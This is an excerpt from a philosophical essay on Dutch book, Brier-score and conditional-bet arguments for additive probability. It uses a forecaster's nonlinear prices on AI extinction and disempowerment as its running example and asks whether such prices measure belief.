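One reply is that dollars are the wrong measure, because the walk and the cab ride also matter, and that the values should add up if we state the payoffs in utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this assumes additive utilities, which is close to what the argument was meant to establish. Decision theorists can derive additive expected utilities from axioms about preference, but a critic can reject one of the axioms. Armendt quotes Richard Jeffrey as saying of an axiom in Jeffrey's own theory, "The axiom is there because we need it."

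De Finetti replied that the stakes should be small. If you bet pennies, no combination of losses will leave you without the fare home. The stakes cannot be too small either, because people may not bother with what Ramsey called "trifles".

Small stakes do restore additivity for some people. The person described earlier, who values gains and losses logarithmically and whose belief is 10%, pays 0.075 for a contract worth 1. For a contract worth 0.01, they pay about 0.0996 per unit, which is almost the linear price of 0.1. But our forecaster's prices are proportional to the stakes, so they aren't additive however small the stakes are. If each contract is worth one cent, the three together still cost 1.15 cents and pay out one cent.

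This is also a problem for Armendt's own defence of the Package Principle. He suggests that people who value a pair of bets at less than the sum of its parts usually do so because they give extra weight to compounded losses. He argues that anyone with that worry should already have objected to doubling the stake on a single bet, and so is rejecting an earlier assumption, that betting odds stay the same across some suitable range of stakes. The corresponding principle in *Stake-Invariant Belief* (Armendt 2007) is that rational belief does not vary with the stakes. Armendt finds this principle built into the model of belief that comes from Ramsey and de Finetti.

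Armendt says that other good grounds for rejecting additivity are hard to find, but our forecaster seems to have one. Doubling the stakes exactly doubles the forecaster's prices, so they accept the assumption about stakes. They value the pair at no more than one contract because extinction and disempowerment share a total probability of 0.3, and the forecaster has no idea how to divide it. Armendt does not discuss such cases because he explicitly sets vague opinions aside. He also concedes that his reply does not cover people who value a pair at *more* than its parts, such as someone who pays more for a broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones together.

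### What earlier purchases change

Miranda and Zaffalon want people to judge each trade in light of what they already own. Someone might then accept *f* after buying *g* but refuse *g* after buying *f*, even though both orders lead to the same holdings. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* gives an extreme example, in which a person who has bet heavily that they will buy no more bets today may sensibly refuse every further bet, however likely it is to win.

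Suppose our forecaster follows this advice and pays for each contract only what it adds to the value of their holdings. They buy the extinction contract for 0.15. Adding disempowerment leaves the holdings worth 0.15, so they pay nothing for it. Adding "neither" makes the holdings worth 1 for certain, so they pay 0.85. They pay 1 in total, whatever the order of the purchases, so the trader gains nothing.

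Armendt considers the order of purchases irrelevant, because the argument concerns the values a person assigns at a single time. But if the trader offers all three contracts at once, the forecaster treats them as a package and pays 1. The forecaster loses money only under rules like de Finetti's, which Wheeler describes as letting an opponent impose any combination of trades at the posted prices. Nobody should post these three prices under such rules, but the rules already include the Package Principle, so they cannot be used to argue for it.

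Miranda and Zaffalon therefore define sure loss relative to the closure operator. If the only rule is dominance, or dominance with scaling, a list of buying prices avoids sure loss as long as no gamble costs more than its best payoff, and our forecaster passes easily. If sums of accepted gambles must also be acceptable, the test is the same as in the linear theory, and the forecaster fails.

Miranda and Zaffalon partly rely on the Package Principle themselves. They study only people whose buying prices never exceed their selling prices, because someone who bought high and sold low would lose for certain, and that reason treats two trades as a package. At our forecaster's prices, no two acceptable trades add up to a sure loss, but three can. Miranda and Zaffalon can say that two trades are special because buying and selling prices would otherwise make little sense as prices. But an account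 of rationality that forbids a sure loss from two trades and allows one from three seems arbitrary.

The forecaster's freedom also has a drawback. The price of the disempowerment contract fell from 0.15 to 0 after they bought the other one, although they had learned nothing about AI. Their listed prices hold only for someone who buys a single contract, but people who read a published list of risks compare its entries and add them up.

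### Scoring the three numbers

De Finetti had another argument that needs no trader. Give each number its Brier penalty, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, and add up the penalties. Wheeler reports de Finetti's result that a list of numbers is a probability exactly when no other list does better in every state. So this test approves the same lists as the betting test. Our forecaster fails it:

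| What happens | Penalty for 0.15, 0.15, 0.85 | Penalty for 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1.4675 | 1.4600 |
| Disempowerment | 1.4675 | 1.4600 |
| Neither | 0.0675 | 0.0600 |

For instance, if extinction happens, the forecaster's penalty is 0.85² + 0.15² + 0.85² = 1.4675. The other list's penalty is 0.0075 lower in every state, which can be explained geometrically by treating each list as a point in three-dimensional space. The three possible truths are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the penalty is the squared distance to the correct one. All three lie on the plane where the coordinates add up to 1, but the forecaster's point does not. Subtracting 0.05 from each number moves the point perpendicularly onto the plane, which brings it closer to every point there. By Pythagoras's theorem, this lowers the squared distance to each possible truth by 3 × 0.05² = 0.0075.

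This argument shows that some set of probabilities beats the forecaster's prices, but which set depends on the questions scored, so it does not establish that the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If we also score the forecaster's price of 0.15 for "either", then probabilities of 0.10 for each catastrophe, 0.20 for "either" and 0.80 for "neither" no longer win in every state. If nothing goes wrong, their penalty is 0.10 and the forecaster's is 0.09. The probabilities nearest to the forecaster's prices are now 0.09 for each catastrophe, 0.18 for "either" and 0.82 for "neither", and they beat the forecaster by 0.009 whatever happens.

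The argument may apply only to beliefs and not to prices. A person who states a belief presumably wants it to be close to the truth, but a buyer has no such aim. A buyer who pays 0.15 for a contract gains 0.85 if the event happens, and incurs no penalty for the distance between 0.15 and 1. De Finetti's test also adds up the penalties for different events, so the answers are assessed together. Taken alone, an answer of 0.15 for extinction can't be faulted, since any other number would incur a larger penalty either if extinction happens or if it doesn't.

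But if the forecaster will actually receive the total penalty, the argument applies to them even under the nonlinear theory. A sheet of answers with a smaller penalty in every state is a better gamble, and better gambles still have higher prices under that theory. The forecaster would therefore refuse to hand in their own price list. They would most value a sheet with 0.075, 0.075 and 0.85. When the figures for the two catastrophes are equal, the total penalty depends only on whether either catastrophe happens. They price that event at 0.15, so they fill in the sheet as though the total risk were 15% and split it equally.

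These figures add up to 1. With the same evidence, the forecaster would report 15% for extinction if we scored only that answer and 7.5% if we scored all three. For surveys, this makes the accuracy argument more persuasive than the Dutch book argument, because a forecaster can refuse to trade bets in packages, but a survey respondent submits all the answers together.

### Conditional bets

A conditional bet is one that the parties cancel, returning any money, unless some event happens. Miranda and Zaffalon show that in the nonlinear theory such bets can be acceptable separately and disastrous in combination. Their example has four abstract states, which we can read as follows:

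| Bet | Rapid AI progress, catastrophe | Rapid, no catastrophe | Slow, catastrophe | Slow, no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if progress is rapid | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only if progress is slow | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The person in the example follows an unusual closure operator. If every gamble they have accepted can lose in at most one state, they must also accept only the gambles that dominate one of these. If any accepted gamble can lose in two or more states, they must accept every gamble, including pure losses. They can coherently accept each conditional bet, because each can lose in only one state. But the combination can lose in two, so accepting it would commit them to accepting pure losses. Yet they will soon learn whether progress is rapid or slow, and in both cases they would be happy with the bet that remains.

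Miranda and Zaffalon propose a further axiom, conglomerability, as a remedy. Suppose that exactly one case on any given list must hold, and that the part of a gamble concerning each case is either acceptable or zero. The axiom requires the person to accept the whole gamble now, unless it is zero everywhere. De Finetti raised the issue for infinitely many cases. With finitely many, the linear theory needs no separate axiom because additivity guarantees the condition. Without additivity, the condition can fail with only two cases, as here. Miranda and Zaffalon recommend the axiom for anyone who works out their future opinions automatically from their present ones.

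In *The Sure Thing*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2021) connect this with the sure-thing principle, by which an action that is better in every case is better overall. They find that where causation plays no part, the principle coincides with conglomerability and follows from coherence over time. This is a good reason to adopt the extra axiom. It also limits which preferences the nonlinear theory can justify, because ranking gambles by price can produce the Allais preferences, which violate the principle.

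Three outcomes are too few to reveal a problem with our forecaster's prices, because any way of dividing them into cases leaves at most one case with two outcomes. So suppose a study will soon rule out one kind of catastrophe, and that if no catastrophe is coming, it is equally likely to rule out either kind.

Suppose a forecaster buys a contract on catastrophe at price μ, and the purchase is cancelled unless the study rules out disempowerment. The contract's expected value is −0.5μ if there is no risk, and 0.3(1 − μ) − 0.35μ if extinction has the full 0.3 probability. These are the ends of the range, and the midpoint is zero when 1.15μ = 0.3, or μ ≈ 0.26. By symmetry, the price is the same if the study rules out extinction. The forecaster therefore prices catastrophe at 0.15 today but knows they will price it at about 0.26 tomorrow, whatever the study finds.

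A trader can exploit this by buying the contract from the forecaster today for 0.16 and selling it back tomorrow for 0.25, for a certain profit of 0.09. This time, taking earlier trades into account doesn't protect the forecaster. Tomorrow they will have the 0.16 but owe 1 if a catastrophe happens, a position they will value at about −0.10. They will therefore prefer to buy the contract back and accept a certain loss of 0.09. They can avoid this loss only by thinking ahead, as with Elga's bets, and refusing to sell today even at a price above the one they published.

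Conglomerability rules out this forecaster's prices but does not require prices to be linear. The person described earlier, who priced each of three equally likely states at 0.2, satisfies conglomerability because they maximise expected utility, which is a sum over states.

### Do the prices measure belief?

A risk estimate is supposed to measure how likely a catastrophe is, but 0.15 for extinction, 0.15 for disempowerment and 0.85 for neither are hard to accept as likelihoods. If the forecaster gave these figures in a thousand situations, they would match what happened only if there were 150 extinctions, 150 disempowerments and 850 cases of neither, or 1,150 outcomes in a thousand situations. The forecaster also gives "either" no higher a figure than extinction alone, as if disempowerment were impossible, yet gives disempowerment 0.15.

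Critics of nonlinear prices can therefore say that these prices express something other than belief, such as the forecaster's attitude to the stakes. Armendt asks whether he has one belief about a storm tomorrow when he might lose his boat and his life, and another when he might have to carry an umbrella. He answers that he has the same belief in both cases, and that people act on a belief more carefully when more is at stake. On that view, a price that falls from 10% to 1% as the contract grows reflects a change in caution, and nobody should report it as a change in the risk.

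That diagnosis doesn't fit our forecaster, whose prices per unit are the same at every stake. No single probability combined with a utility function can explain these prices either, because someone who thinks disempowerment is at all possible, and who prefers more money to less, will always pay more for a contract on "either" than for one on extinction alone. The prices reflect a range of opinion and the forecaster's habit of taking the midpoint.

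Miranda and Zaffalon reply, as described earlier, with the behavioural argument that we can observe people's prices but not the beliefs and values behind them. On this view, it is a mistake to ask which part of a price comes from belief.

The reply is right that a price alone cannot settle the matter, and it also has some force against the other side. David Christensen tried to separate the Dutch book argument from behaviour by considering "simple agents", who value only money and value it linearly. If such agents had incoherent beliefs, bets that are certain to lose would look fair to them, so he concluded that incoherent beliefs are defective in everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the fault lies in the beliefs and preferences together, not in the beliefs alone.

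But besides prices, we can also observe which urn of known composition a person would match to each event, as in the earlier comparison. The person who priced three equally likely states at 0.2 each would match each state to an urn with one-third red balls, so the three chances would add up to 1. Our forecaster would choose an urn with 15% red balls for extinction, for disempowerment and for "either" alike. The comparison therefore recovers a probability for the first person and shows that there is none to recover for the forecaster, although both sets of prices are exact and nonlinear.

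Armendt distinguishes the claim that betting odds *define* a degree of belief from the claim that belief is a state of mind which betting odds usually indicate under suitable conditions. The behavioural reply conflates the two. He considers the first inessential to the orthodox theory. The second seems closer to what people want from a forecast, because someone who asks for a p(doom) is asking about the danger, not just about how the forecaster trades.

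Defenders of linearity have to concede that consistency alone does not prove additivity. The Dutch book argument assumes additivity for packages of bets, and de Finetti's scoring argument assumes it for packages of answers. A forecaster who refuses both kinds of package and plans ahead before each trade cannot be forced into a loss. Even when payoffs are measured in utility, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes only that incoherence is a defect in how a person evaluates options, given idealising assumptions about how belief guides those evaluations.

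Defenders of nonlinear prices have to concede more when the subject is risk. They need conglomerability or something like it for today's prices to guide tomorrow's decisions, and they have to specify the stakes and other holdings for which each price applies. They also cannot present 0.15 as a 15% chance of extinction when no probability fits the rest of the list. The 0.15 is an offer to trade, and a reader who wants to know the chance of extinction would learn more from the underlying range of 0 to 0.3.
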